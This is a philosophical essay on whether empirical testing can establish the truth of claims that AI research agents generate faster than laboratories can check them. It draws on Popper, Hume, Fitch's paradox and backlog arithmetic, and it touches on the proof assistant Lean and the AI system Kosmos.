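# Whether Empirical Testing Can Establish the Truth of Knowledge Produced Faster Than It Can Be Checked

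## Truth, knowledge and testing: the terms of the question

Empirical testing is the practice of comparing what a claim predicts with what people observe. Scientists ordinarily use it to find out whether a drug works, an alloy resists corrosion, or a model of groundwater flow deserves trust. Testing takes time, but for most of the history of science this mattered less because good hypotheses took time too. When a source produces claims about the world much faster than anyone can test them, can testing still establish which are true? Philosophers were arguing about what tests can establish long before there were computers, and most of what they worked out applies whatever the source of the claims. The question arises now because of AI systems called research agents, which are language models with a goal, tools such as databases and code, and software that lets them plan and correct their work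 over many steps.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a report based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes the contrast in terms borrowed from Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by conjectures and refutations. Agents have made conjectures abundant and fairly inexpensive. Refutations are still slow and expensive because they require laboratories, materials, skilled people and institutions. In one case from 2024, an agent took two days to propose the hypothesis that José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working to prove. Laboratory work has not sped up to a comparable degree. A program may rank a new catalyst first among thousands of candidates, but someone still has to synthesise it and measure what it does. Several companies are building automated laboratories,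 but these are at present costly, immature and useful only in some fields, and they will not shorten the three weeks that a cell line may need to grow.

This diagnosis comes from a company that builds research agents, and it rests on individual cases and expert judgement, with no count of how many claims agents make or how many anyone tests. The change it describes is also one of degree, since most scientists never lacked ideas, as Google DeepMind concedes, and many already struggled to get time at the facilities they needed. But people working on quite different software have reached the same view. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) discusses programs that search data for equations. These programs produce formulas quickly, and the hard part is now telling which formulas describe something real and which merely fit the data.

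### What the word "knowledge" takes for granted

Describing all this as knowledge arriving faster than anyone can check it is too generous. Take the claim that a certain compound slows scarring of the liver. It may be true, someone may believe it on good grounds, scientists may have validated it, and someone may understand why it holds. These are different achievements, and a fast source of claims might deliver some without the others.

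Whether the claim is true depends on the compound and the liver, not on what anyone has found out about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a coin that lands heads when nobody ever looks. It is still true that the coin landed heads. So a system could produce many truths even if nobody could tell them from the falsehoods around them.

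Knowledge requires more than truth. On the traditional analysis, a person knows a claim when it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The last condition rules out lucky guesses. Most philosophers now think these conditions are not sufficient, because of cases like one from Dharmottara, an eighth-century Indian philosopher. Travellers on a hot day see a mirage and believe there is water ahead. When they reach the spot, they happen to find water under a rock. Their belief was true and their grounds were ordinary, but they did not know there was water there. Some philosophers also recognise a looser sense of "know" in which true belief is enough, as when a teacher counts how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Hardly anyone, however, denies that knowledge requires truth.

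Calling untested output "knowledge" assumes that it is true, and usually also that someone has good grounds for it, but testing was supposed to help show both. "Claim" is the safer word, since a claim can be true or false, well supported or not. An untested claim may still have good grounds. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified when the process that produced it usually yields truths. On that view, a reliable enough source could supply the grounds without a test of each claim, but someone would have to show that the source is that reliable.

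Plausibility does not establish truth. Developers often train language models on human ratings, and as Cornelio and colleagues point out, this rewards output that appears correct to the raters. A model trained this way can offer a persuasive rationale for a false claim as readily as for a true one.

A claim is validated once it passes a check that the relevant community accepts as sufficient. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) compares a valid model to a valid contract, one that nobody has nullified. Validation in this sense confers legitimacy. The model may also be true, but its validity does not show that it is. Oreskes and her colleagues were objecting to stronger definitions, such as the US Department of Energy's, which described validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the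 behavior of the real world". In their view, no comparison with data could determine this.

The standard for accepting a claim also varies by field. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, notes that physicists often rely on mathematical consistency and reproducible experiments, while in medicine the standard may be a clinical trial. (Cory-Wright also co-wrote *The Need for Verification*, so the two are not independent sources.) Because people set these standards, they can validate a false claim, and scientists have had to withdraw many such claims because a measurement was flawed or a result would not replicate. A true claim can also go unvalidated for decades because nobody has had the time or money to check it.

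Understanding something takes more than knowing that it is true. A person can know that it is raining without knowing why, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). To understand is to grasp how things depend on one another: in the liver case, how the compound acts on the cells, and what would happen at another dose or in another tissue. Mathematics may be the first field where discoveries outpace understanding. Alex Davies, who helps lead Google DeepMind's work on the subject, can imagine a world in which machines make the discoveries and mathematicians work on understanding them and deciding which questions are worth pursuing. But feeling that one understands an explanation is poor evidence that it is true. The philosopher Carl Hempel observed that an explanation can completely resolve a listener's puzzlement and still be useless as science.

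### Proofs, records and experiments

How far checking lags behind production depends on what the check requires. Checking a proof requires only the proof and the rules of inference. A mathematician, or an agent, can write a proof that there are infinitely many primes in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and a computer will then check every step. This usually takes seconds or minutes for a single proof of moderate length, though translating an informal argument into Lean can take much longer. A human referee may need months to check a long proof on paper.

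A test against existing data requires observations recorded before the claim was put forward. Oreskes and colleagues describe a routine example from hydrology. Modellers divide their measurements of a groundwater system into two parts, adjust the model until it reproduces the first part, then run it and compare the results with the second, without drilling a new well. Such a comparison may take minutes or hours of computing if the data are clean, but months or years if someone has to assemble and interpret them. Google DeepMind suggests that, with secure access for agents, an analysis that now takes years of doctoral work could run in days, but this is a forecast.

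The speed is possible partly because other people have already spent years collecting the data. It also has a drawback that the hydrologists know well. When the model fits the second part of the data poorly, as it typically does, they adjust the model again. They have then used the second part to fit the model, so it no longer provides a separate test.

A new experiment has no result until someone has run it. To find out whether certain existing drugs would act against liver scarring, Gary Peltz of Stanford University had to put them on live human liver cells and wait for the cells to respond. Such work commonly takes weeks, and trials in people take far longer. *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives several months for Phase 1 (mainly safety and dosage), several months to two years for Phase 2, and one to four years for Phase 3, the large trials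 meant to show whether the drug helps. The Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* adds 2 to 6.5 years of laboratory and animal work before these trials. At the upper end, the total is more than twelve years for one drug.

The FDA's figures imply that about 6 or 7 of every hundred drugs that enter clinical trials pass all three phases, since roughly 70% move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25–30% from Phase 3. Some of the others are dropped for commercial reasons, so the failure rate does not measure how many of the original claims were false. But all of the drugs had laboratory evidence behind them when their trials began, so the failure rate gives some idea of how much the results of an accepted check can differ from those of a more demanding one.

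### Deductive and inductive support

These checks differ in the kind of support they give as well as in speed. If the premises of a valid deductive argument are true, its conclusion must be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes this as the transmission of truth, but notes a drawback: the conclusion contains only information that was already in the premises, at least implicitly. A mathematician can therefore prove a theorem from axioms, but a proof can show what a compound does in a liver only if its premises include facts about livers, which someone has to get by observation.

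The conclusion of an inductive argument goes beyond its premises. If 200 treated tissue samples all scarred less than untreated ones, that is a reason to expect the same of the next sample, and of such samples in general, but the next one could still scar badly. Inductive support comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) suggests measuring it on a numerical scale, with deductive proof counting as total support.

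A successful test gives only inductive support, whether the data are old or new. Oreskes and colleagues illustrate why with an author who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. A visitor who finds the author at home cannot conclude that it is raining, because the author may have stayed in to work in fine weather. Similarly, the claim about the compound predicts less scarring, but less scarring may appear for some other reason. A failed prediction has a different logic, which is why Popper thought that tests could refute claims but never establish them.

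David Hume raised the more general problem behind this in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, published in 1748. He asked what entitles anyone to infer that bread will nourish people tomorrow from the fact that it has nourished them up to now. Pure logic does not, since there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change. Experience does not either, since every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, and defending that assumption by pointing to past successes is circular. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs this as a dilemma in which the principle that nature is uniform must be justified either by reasoning independent of experience, which cannot establish it, or by reasoning from experience, which presupposes it. Hume thought that people learn from experience out of custom,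 and that only "a fool or madman" would reject the authority of experience. Kant replied that some substantive principles about the world can be justified independently of experience. Others have tried to show by reason alone that inductive conclusions are at least probable, and a fair number of philosophers accept that the problem has no solution.

Hume's problem of induction is the same however fast claims arrive. It would apply in full to a science that produced one hypothesis a decade, so if it prevents testing from establishing anything, slow laboratories are not the cause. It also gives new experiments no special advantage over archives. Hume wrote that past experience gives direct information only about the particular objects and period it covered, which is as true of yesterday's experiment as of a database.

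### Three senses of "establish"

In its strictest sense, "establish" means to prove beyond the possibility of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) discusses a precise version of this standard, in which a claim *p* based on grounds *j* is certain only if the probability of *p* given *j* is 1 and the probability of *j* is also 1. The grounds then seem to need certain grounds of their own, and so on endlessly. Claims about nature fail both conditions, because inductive grounds leave room for error and the measurements behind them may be wrong. These uncertainties compound. If the data would make a claim 95% probable, but are only 98% likely to be sound, the claim is guaranteed a probability of only about 93% (0.95 × 0.98). Oreskes and colleagues conclude that proof in this sense is possible only in closed formal systems such as logic and mathematics.

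A weaker demand is that the grounds make the claim highly probable rather than certain. Many philosophers hold that people can know something on such grounds, provided it is true. The threshold for "highly probable" is partly a matter of convention and varies between sciences.

"Establish" can also mean to give sufficient warrant for action. Descartes called something close to this "moral certainty", which is enough certainty to regulate our behaviour even though, absolutely speaking, the belief might be false. In a 1965 lecture quoted by Rosner (2015), the British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill said that all scientific work is incomplete and later findings may upset it, but that this does not free anyone to ignore the knowledge they have or to put off the action it seems to demand. The lecture is famous for nine considerations to weigh before calling an association causal. Teachers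 of epidemiology have often turned these into a checklist, but *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* points out that Hill never claimed to be creating one.

When to act depends on what is at stake as well as on the evidence, so a checklist is unlikely to settle it. If there is a 30% chance that a well is poisoned and there is another well nearby, it is sensible to use the other one, even though the claim that the first is poisoned is probably false. A 95% chance that a drug is harmless may be far too low to justify giving it to millions of healthy people.

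## The argument that testing must fall behind truth

The lag argument holds that when claims arrive faster than people can test them, validated truth must fall further and further behind truth. Hume's doubts about induction, by contrast, apply however fast claims arrive. In its strongest form, the lag argument has six premises.

1. Whether a claim is true does not depend on whether anyone has tested it.
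2. The production rate is higher than the checking rate, and stays higher.
3. Each test settles about one claim.
4. The data people already hold do not settle the claims.
5. A fair share of the claims are true.
6. Only a test can validate a claim.

If all six premises hold, the number of true claims awaiting validation keeps growing. Premises 3, 4 and 6 tie the checking rate to the number of new tests, so, given premise 2, a backlog builds up. By premise 5 the backlog contains truths, and by premise 1 they are true before they are validated. Many researchers now warn of a similar gap between producing knowledge and checking it, but most rely on only some of the premises, and they usually hope to close the gap rather than show that it is inevitable.

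### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose a system produces 10,000 claims a year, and laboratories can run 500 tests a year, each of which correctly determines whether one claim is true. After five years, the laboratories have tested 2,500 of the system's 50,000 claims, leaving 47,500 untested. If half of all the claims are true and the laboratories choose which ones to test at random, about 23,750 of the untested claims are true.

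More generally, take *P* claims and *C* tests a year, and let *b* be the share of claims that are true. With random picking, the expected number of truths waiting after *T* years is

*b* × (*P* − *C*) × *T*

In the example, the number of untested truths grows by 4,750 a year, but the tested share of claims stays at 5%. Testing therefore falls "ever further behind" in number but not in proportion. The tested share shrinks only if production grows faster than testing. If production doubled every year from the same start, the system would make 310,000 claims in five years, and 2,500 tests would cover 0.8% of them.

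Choosing claims more carefully helps less than one might expect. If the laboratories tested only true claims, they would validate 2,500 truths, compared with about 1,250 under random selection, and 22,500 would remain untested. Selection matters much more when truths are rare. If only 2% of the claims were true, the system would produce 200 truths a year, and 500 perfectly chosen tests could cover them all. The lag therefore persists under perfect selection only if the "fair share" in premise 5 is larger than the ratio of tests to claims, which is 5% here.

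Any particular claim can still be tested. A laboratory that wants to check claim number 31,207 can test it next. If laboratories took the claims in order of arrival and never stopped, they would get to every one, although the backlog would grow by 9,500 claims a year and the 50,000th claim, made at the end of year 5, would have to wait until year 100. Bertrand Russell made the same point about Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel. If Shandy took a year to write up each day of his life, he would fall further and further behind, but if he lived for ever, he would eventually write up every day. Real laboratories don't last for ever or work in order, so they will probably never get to some claims. Those claims could still be tested if the laboratories had enough time and money.

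### Whether production stays ahead

Almost everyone who warns of a gap relies on premise 2. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that the cost of one more hypothesis is approaching zero, while the cost of testing it physically will probably not fall much without major investment. Their best evidence comes from medicine. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug approved in the United States roughly doubles every nine years, and clinical trials need volunteers, who are in short supply. AI could make the shortage worse if it helps to tailor treatments to ever narrower groups of patients, because each trial would have fewer people to recruit from. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more abstract and covers all kinds of work, not only science. It models a race between two cost curves, in which the cost of automating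 a task falls exponentially while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience.

These reasons suggest that the gap will last, but they don't guarantee it. Tomašev and colleagues themselves mention genome sequencing, where the cost of a full human genome has dropped by several orders of magnitude. Some of the work of checking also comes from habits that people could change. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, most of them in computing. The developers of 83% of the systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

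Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that checking can keep up only if the resources needed to check one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stay within what the scientific community has available. Writing a plausible paper used to take so much labour that the number stayed manageable. Ma argues that better AI alone will not restore the balance, because a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while someone still has to apply a better checker to each paper separately. This is premise 3 applied to papers instead of claims. As a remedy, Ma proposes that researchers publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions alongside each paper so that others can check it piece by piece. Cornelio and colleagues warn that hypotheses are already straining verification, and want to automate more of the checking. Both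 warnings need only the first half of premise 2, that production is ahead now. The lag argument's claim that testing must fall behind depends on the second half, which is a forecast.

Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, gives the gap a formula and predicts that, if it persists, institutions will stop filtering claims and start merely passing them on. Let *V* be the rate at which new documents enter a field and *C* the field's capacity to evaluate them. Singh then defines

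*R*(*t*) = d*C*/d*t* − d*V*/d*t*

and treats a long run of negative values as a sign of approaching collapse. Unfortunately this compares how quickly the two rates are changing, not the rates themselves. In the example above both rates are constant, so *R* is zero and the formula registers no mismatch, although 9,500 claims join the backlog every year. *R* can also be negative while reviewers have capacity to spare. Singh analysed no data and offers the formula as something for others to measure, so the paper states a version of premise 2 without giving evidence for it.

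If premise 2 failed, the backlog could shrink. With 20,000 tests a year, the laboratories in the example would clear all 47,500 waiting claims in under five years. Some delay would remain even then, because scientists accept only certain kinds of evidence. An essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, whose rules exclude some good evidence. As a result, science has often reached a truth later than a few farsighted individuals did. A strict standard delays each validation, but it does not by itself make the backlog grow.

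### What one test can settle

Premise 3 matters because the checking rate is the number of claims checked per year, not the number of experiments run. If each test settled twenty claims, 500 tests a year would keep up with 10,000 claims. Claims about the same cells or the same alloy overlap, and one set of measurements may bear on many of them, though it is hard to say how many it can validate.

If premise 4 were false, much of the checking could run at the speed of computers. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI systems can compare hypotheses with earlier experimental results at a scale no individual researcher could match, even where new experiments remain the slowest step. Tomašev and colleagues agree that AI systems should use old data to discard weak hypotheses but deny that this can replace experiments. Observational records show which things occur together,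 which is the lowest rung of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the ladder of causation. Hospital records might show less scarring in patients who took a drug, for example, because doctors tended to give it to healthier patients. To conclude that the drug caused the difference, or to predict what it would do under new conditions, an analyst has to add assumptions that the records do not supply. This objection is weaker against archives of past experiments, in which someone did intervene, but those experiments may not have been designed to test the new claim.

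Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe Kosmos, an AI system that spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and reading the literature. They gave it measurements from an experiment in which cooling had protected the brains of mice from injury. Like the scientists who ran the experiment, Kosmos found that cooling had affected nucleotide metabolism more than anything else. It also concluded that the brains were recycling nucleotides rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this second conclusion was not definitive, because the data included only the amount of each substance, not how fast the brains were making it or using it up. More computing could not have supplied those rates. Premise 4 can therefore fail for one claim and hold for another drawn from the same data.

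Premise 6 is plainly false in mathematics, where, as Ding and colleagues note, proof assistants such as Lean can check proofs. Yet a bottleneck can return if validation means acceptance by human reviewers. Thang Luong, who led the development of a proof-writing agent called Aletheia at Google DeepMind, foresees "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Outside mathematics, Cornelio and colleagues count a derivation from established theory as verification, alongside a comparison with data, so their warning does not depend on premise 6. Tomašev and colleagues come much closer to the premise, since they hold that science depends on finding causes and that this requires experiments. One might also certify a source as reliable and then accept its claims. Deriving a claim from theory and certifying its source both still need some observation, but not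 a new test for every claim.

### Whether truth waits for inquiry

Validated truth can fall behind truth only if a claim can be true without having passed a check. Hardly anyone defends the opposing view, that being true simply means having passed a check. On that view, a published result would be true until its authors retracted it.

Two more careful views also tie truth to inquiry. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American pragmatist, held that the truth is what inquirers would agree on at the limit of inquiry. The British philosopher Michael Dummett held that any truth is verifiable. Both views allow a claim in the backlog to be true before anyone tests it, even though they seem to conflict with premise 1. For Peirce, it is enough that inquirers would agree on the claim if they ever got to it, and for Dummett, that a laboratory could verify it if it had the time. The lag argument can therefore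 rely on a weaker premise than premise 1, namely that truth does not depend on a test that someone has *already* carried out.

A short proof threatens to remove this middle ground. Frederic Fitch published it in 1963, having received it in 1945 from an anonymous referee. The referee was the logician Alonzo Church, as scholars discovered only in 2005. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) states the proof in terms of knowledge, but it also works for validation if "validate" means validate correctly, by anyone at any time:

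1. Suppose that some claim *p* is true and nobody ever validates it.
2. Then the longer statement "*p*, and nobody ever validates *p*" is also true.
3. Suppose too that, for every truth, it is possible for someone to validate it. Then someone could validate the longer statement.
4. Whoever validates "A and B" thereby validates A and validates B. So in that case someone would validate *p*.
5. She would also correctly validate the second half, that nobody ever validates *p*. The second half would then have to be true, so somebody would validate *p* and nobody would, which is a contradiction.
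6. So nobody could validate the longer statement, and the suppositions in steps 1 and 3 cannot both hold.

In symbols, with *V* for "someone at some time validates" and ◇ for "it is possible that":

∀*p* (*p* → ◇*Vp*) ⊢ ∀*p* (*p* → *Vp*)

If every truth can be validated, then every truth is validated by someone at some time. A philosopher who holds that all truths can be validated therefore seems committed to saying that they all are, and a single truth that is never tested would refute her. Real checks sometimes pass falsehoods, but this does not help her much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that related paradoxes arise for attitudes that do not guarantee truth, such as rational belief.

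The proof supports the lag argument less than it may seem to. It concerns truths that nobody ever validates, while a backlog consists of truths that nobody has validated yet. Someone could validate the statement "*p*, and nobody had validated *p* by the end of 2026" in 2027 without any paradox. Even when nobody ever validates *p*, the proof shows only that nobody can validate the longer statement "*p*, and nobody ever validates *p*", so the claim about the liver remains as testable as before. Like Hume's problem, the proof also doesn't depend on how fast knowledge is produced or checked.

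Philosophers have tried to avoid this conclusion in several ways. Timothy Williamson pointed out that the argument's last step, from "there is no truth that nobody ever validates" to "someone validates every truth", relies on cancelling a double negation. Intuitionistic logic, which Dummett favoured on other grounds, does not allow this. But even intuitionistic logic implies that if nobody ever validates *p*, then *p* is false. That is hard to accept when *p* is a claim about a compound that nobody happened to test. Dorothy Edgington replied that someone in a different possible situation, where people did test *p*, could know that *p* is true and untested in our situation. Williamson objected that it is unclear how a person there could think about exactly our situation.

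Other replies restrict the principle that all truths are verifiable. Neil Tennant applies it to a statement only if supposing that someone knows the statement leads to no contradiction. In 2001 Dummett proposed applying it directly only to "basic" statements and defining the truth of complex statements in terms of them. Both restrictions exclude the troublesome long statement. Critics object that the only reason for Tennant's restriction is to avoid the paradox, and they have constructed similar paradoxes that it does not seem to block. Dummett's restriction leaves out many complex statements that people can obviously know. Philosophers disagree about whether the proof goes wrong, and where.

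The lag argument does not depend on the outcome. If the proof is sound and some truths are never tested, then some truths cannot be validated even in principle, and the views of Peirce and Dummett do not threaten premise 1. If Edgington or Tennant is right, an ordinary claim can still be true and verifiable before anyone verifies it. The intuitionistic reply matters only for claims that nobody will ever test, since on that view no such claim can be an untested truth.

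### A lag behind claims or a lag behind truths

Premise 5 is harder to defend, because the figure of 23,750 waiting truths depends on an assumption that half the claims were true. Without that assumption, the backlog of 47,500 claims could contain any number of truths from none to 47,500, and the production and checking rates do not narrow that range. Without some validation, one can show only that testing lags behind claims, not that it lags behind truths.

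Most of the people who warn of a gap show no more than this. Singh explicitly sets aside whether individual claims are true. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* cites the growing number of submissions to machine-learning conferences and journals, which measures output. Ma worries about plausible but unreliable papers piling up, which does not suggest that a high share of claims are true. Cornelio and colleagues note that in drug discovery and materials science "discovery" often just means identifying a promising candidate, before anyone has verified it, so a count of such discoveries is a count of claims.

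Premise 5 also conflicts somewhat with the gloomier accounts of checking. *The Verification Bottleneck* reports that current AI detects only 21% of the errors in manuscripts, and warns that valid and invalid claims could become indistinguishable. If that happened, nobody could estimate how many truths were in the backlog. The more completely checking fails, the less reason there is to say that truths are going unvalidated.

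A defender of the argument might drop premise 5. If every claim is either true or false, then either the claim or its denial is true, so 47,500 untested claims leave 47,500 truths unvalidated, however many of the claims are true. But a great many of these truths could be negative results, such as "this compound does nothing for liver scarring". Those have some value, since they save other people the trouble of trying. Still, the conclusion is now only that unanswered questions are accumulating, which is weaker than the fear that cures are sitting unnoticed in a database.

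A more promising approach is to estimate the share of true claims from a tested sample. The laboratories in the example have tested 2,500 claims. If they picked them at random and half turned out to be true, the share among all the claims is probably between 48% and 52% (a 95% confidence interval), which means roughly 22,800 to 24,700 true claims in the backlog. The precision of the estimated share depends on how many claims the laboratories have tested and hardly at all on how many are waiting. A source's track record on earlier claims could serve the same purpose if the new claims are similar. Supporting premise 5 therefore requires some validation, but far less than clearing the backlog would.

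Real samples have been much smaller. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked scientists to reproduce each one or look for support in the literature. The scientists judged 79.4% accurate. Most of the statements described an analysis of existing data or summarised published work. Among those that combined the two into an interpretation, where most of the new ideas would be expected, only 57.9% were judged accurate, which implies 11 out of 19. The sample was not random, and even a random sample with that result would be compatible with a true share from about 36% to 77%. Rerunning an analysis on the same data is also an easier test than a new experiment.

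Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked three hypotheses from Kosmos about the biology of radiation, comparing each with what randomly chosen genes would show:

- Kosmos had proposed that the activity of a gene called CDO1 predicts how strongly certain other genes in breast cancer cells respond to radiation. Only 0.39% of random genes did as well, and Nusrat and Nusrat counted this as a success.
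- A 12-gene signature for the recurrence of prostate cancer ranked patients better than most random signatures did, but the size of its effect was unremarkable. They called this one uncertain.
- The third hypothesis linked the activity of DNA-repair genes to a later response to radiation. About three-quarters of random gene sets showed a correlation at least as strong, and they called the hypothesis false.

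The last verdict seems too harsh, since the comparison used only four cell lines, too few to refute much. Nusrat and Nusrat also tested the hypotheses on the same datasets Kosmos had analysed. Even if all three verdicts are right, one success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

Judging claims by how good they look is no substitute for testing a larger sample. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that AI-generated ideas lose more of their apparent merit than human ideas do once researchers carry them out, so an estimate based on appearances would probably be too high. A large random sample would avoid this problem but would still not identify the true claims. The laboratories could know that about half of their 47,500 untested claims are true without knowing which ones.

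## The view that tests can refute but never establish

Popper held that even a laboratory with unlimited time could find out only that some of its claims are false, not which ones are true. *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959; first published in German in 1934) describes testing as entirely deductive. Scientists put forward a guess and work out what follows from it. Without running any experiments, they can check that its consequences don't contradict one another, that it isn't true merely by definition, and that it would be an advance on existing theories if it survived testing. Then they derive predictions, preferably ones that conflict with current theory, and compare them with what happens.

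A failed prediction refutes whatever implies it by *modus tollens*, the rule that if *t* implies *p*, and *p* is false, then *t* is false. Popper's example in *Theories*, a chapter of the same book, assumes that any thread breaks when its load exceeds its strength, that a particular thread can bear one pound, and that someone hangs two pounds from it. Together these assumptions imply that the thread will break, so if it holds, at least one of them is false. If it breaks, the general law is still unproven, because it could fail for another thread.

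Popper calls a claim "corroborated" when it has survived serious attempts to refute it, and he means this only as a report of how the claim has done so far. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, he denies that surviving tests makes a theory true or even probable. Any principle that let scientists infer probability from past tests would need a further principle to support it, and so on without end.

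### What speed changes

On this view, as with Hume's problem, testing did not establish truth even when science was slow. Newton's mechanics passed more than two centuries of tests, some of them extremely precise, before relativity replaced it.

Popper thought that the origin of an idea has no bearing on its logical standing, so it does not matter whether a guess comes from a person or a program. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), who follow Popper, argue in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* that AI cannot formulate new scientific explanations because it works by the inductive methods he rejected. The agent that arrived at Penadés's hypothesis in two days is evidence against their claim, which Popper's account of testing does not require.

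Speed does change how many guesses never face a serious attempt at refutation. In the earlier example, a system made 10,000 claims a year and laboratories could test 500. The other 9,500 are unrefuted only because nobody has tried to refute them. Being unrefuted is some recommendation for a theory that many people have attacked, but not for these untested claims.

Popper's rules add to the shortage of tests. He counted a claim as refuted only when scientists found a reproducible effect that contradicted it, so refuting one claim takes at least two runs of an experiment and often more. He also held that testing never ends, because anyone who decides that a claim needs no further test "retires from the game" of science. A laboratory that followed this rule would have to divide its 500 tests between new claims and claims that had already survived testing.

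A single test result can refute many claims at once. For example, 300 of the system's claims might each imply that liver cells carry a certain receptor. Finding the receptor would leave all 300 unsettled, but if the cells turn out not to carry it, all 300 are false.

### Which claims a test can refute

Whether tests can refute or verify a claim depends on its logical form. The law of conservation of energy implies that there are no perpetual motion machines anywhere, at any time. One working machine would refute it, but no search could verify it. One white raven would verify the claim that white ravens exist, but nobody can search the whole universe to refute it. Popper calls both kinds of claim "unilaterally decidable". Tests can therefore establish some claims, such as that a certain kind of thing exists, provided the observation is sound.

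Claims of the sort that research agents make take several forms. The table assumes that the observations themselves are correct.

| Claim | Form | Can observation verify it? | Can observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compound of this family harms liver cells | Universal | No | Yes, with one harmful compound |
| Some compound stops liver scarring | Existential | Yes, with one such compound | No |
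| None of the 4,000 patients in this database took both drugs | Universal over a finite list | Yes, by going through the list | Yes |
| This tissue sample scarred less than that one | Particular | Yes | Yes |
| For every strain of this bacterium, some antibiotic kills it | Mixed | No | No |
| This drug lowers the risk of relapse by 20% on average | Statistical | No | Only by convention |

When a claim is statistical, any run of results is possible even if the claim is true, so scientists have to decide how improbable a result must be before they count it as a refutation. A program can verify in seconds a claim about what an existing database contains, but that does not verify a claim about patients in general, which goes beyond the database.

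"This compound blocks this enzyme" is usually a universal claim, although it looks particular, because "this compound" normally refers to a kind of molecule rather than the contents of one test tube. A successful experiment therefore verifies only one instance of the claim. The claim is also vague about conditions. If it means that the compound blocks the enzyme at body temperature and at a stated dose, a reproducible failure under those conditions would refute it. If it means only that the compound blocks the enzyme under *some* conditions, one success would verify it and no failure could refute it.

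A system could therefore improve its record by making vaguer claims, but Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, prefers a bold answer to an interesting problem, even one that soon turns out to be false, to a string of dull truths. He thought that a claim's content grows with what it rules out, and "some compound stops liver scarring" rules out almost nothing that anyone could observe. He even classed such bare claims that something exists as unscientific, which is hard to reconcile with people's interest in whether a disease has a cure. His answer was that they become testable as part of a larger theory. For example, attempts to find element 72, hafnium, failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, which gave chemists something definite to look for.

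### What a failed prediction refutes

In the example of the thread, the failed prediction showed that at least one of the assumptions was false, but not which one. Perhaps the law was wrong, or perhaps someone had misread the weight. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that this is the normal situation in physics. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point in 1951 to all beliefs, including those of logic. In symbols, if a theory *T* implies a prediction *P* only together with auxiliary assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, then a false *P* shows only that

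not (*T* and *A*₁ and … and *A*ₙ)

In the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. Rather than give up those laws, Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England gave up the auxiliary assumption that no other planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 the German astronomer Johann Galle looked where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place.

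Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit. The point of its orbit closest to the sun was shifting slightly faster than Newton's laws implied, by about 43 seconds of arc per century on modern figures. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the shift without an extra planet. Le Verrier had reasoned the same way in both cases, and he could not have known from the reasoning alone that it would succeed for Uranus and fail for Mercury.

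Popper accepted the logical point. He wrote that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", since a defender can always question the experiment or add an assumption. He therefore proposed a rule that scientists should accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system easier to refute. The assumption that Neptune existed meets this rule, because anyone with a good telescope could look for the planet. Popper's own example of an acceptable addition was Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons in an atom from sharing the same state. He rejected the proposal that bodies shrink as they move through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. The proposal explained why an experiment had failed to detect the ether, but he thought it had no testable consequences of its own. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later showed that it did have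 some, and Popper conceded the mistake, so the rule can be hard to apply even with hindsight.

A system that produces claims quickly can produce assumptions to rescue them just as easily. If a compound fails to block an enzyme, a language model can immediately generate possible reasons, such as an impure batch, too low a dose, or the wrong type of cell. Popper's rule would exclude the untestable assumptions, but each testable one needs a test. Suppose a share *f* of tests fail and each failure leads to *k* testable assumptions. Each test then removes one item from the queue and adds, on average, *f* × *k* new ones. If 60% of the 500 tests fail and each failure leads to three such assumptions, the laboratories complete 500 tests but have 900 new ones to run, before the system makes any new claims. At that failure rate, the queue shrinks only if each failure leads to fewer than 1.67 testable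 assumptions on average.

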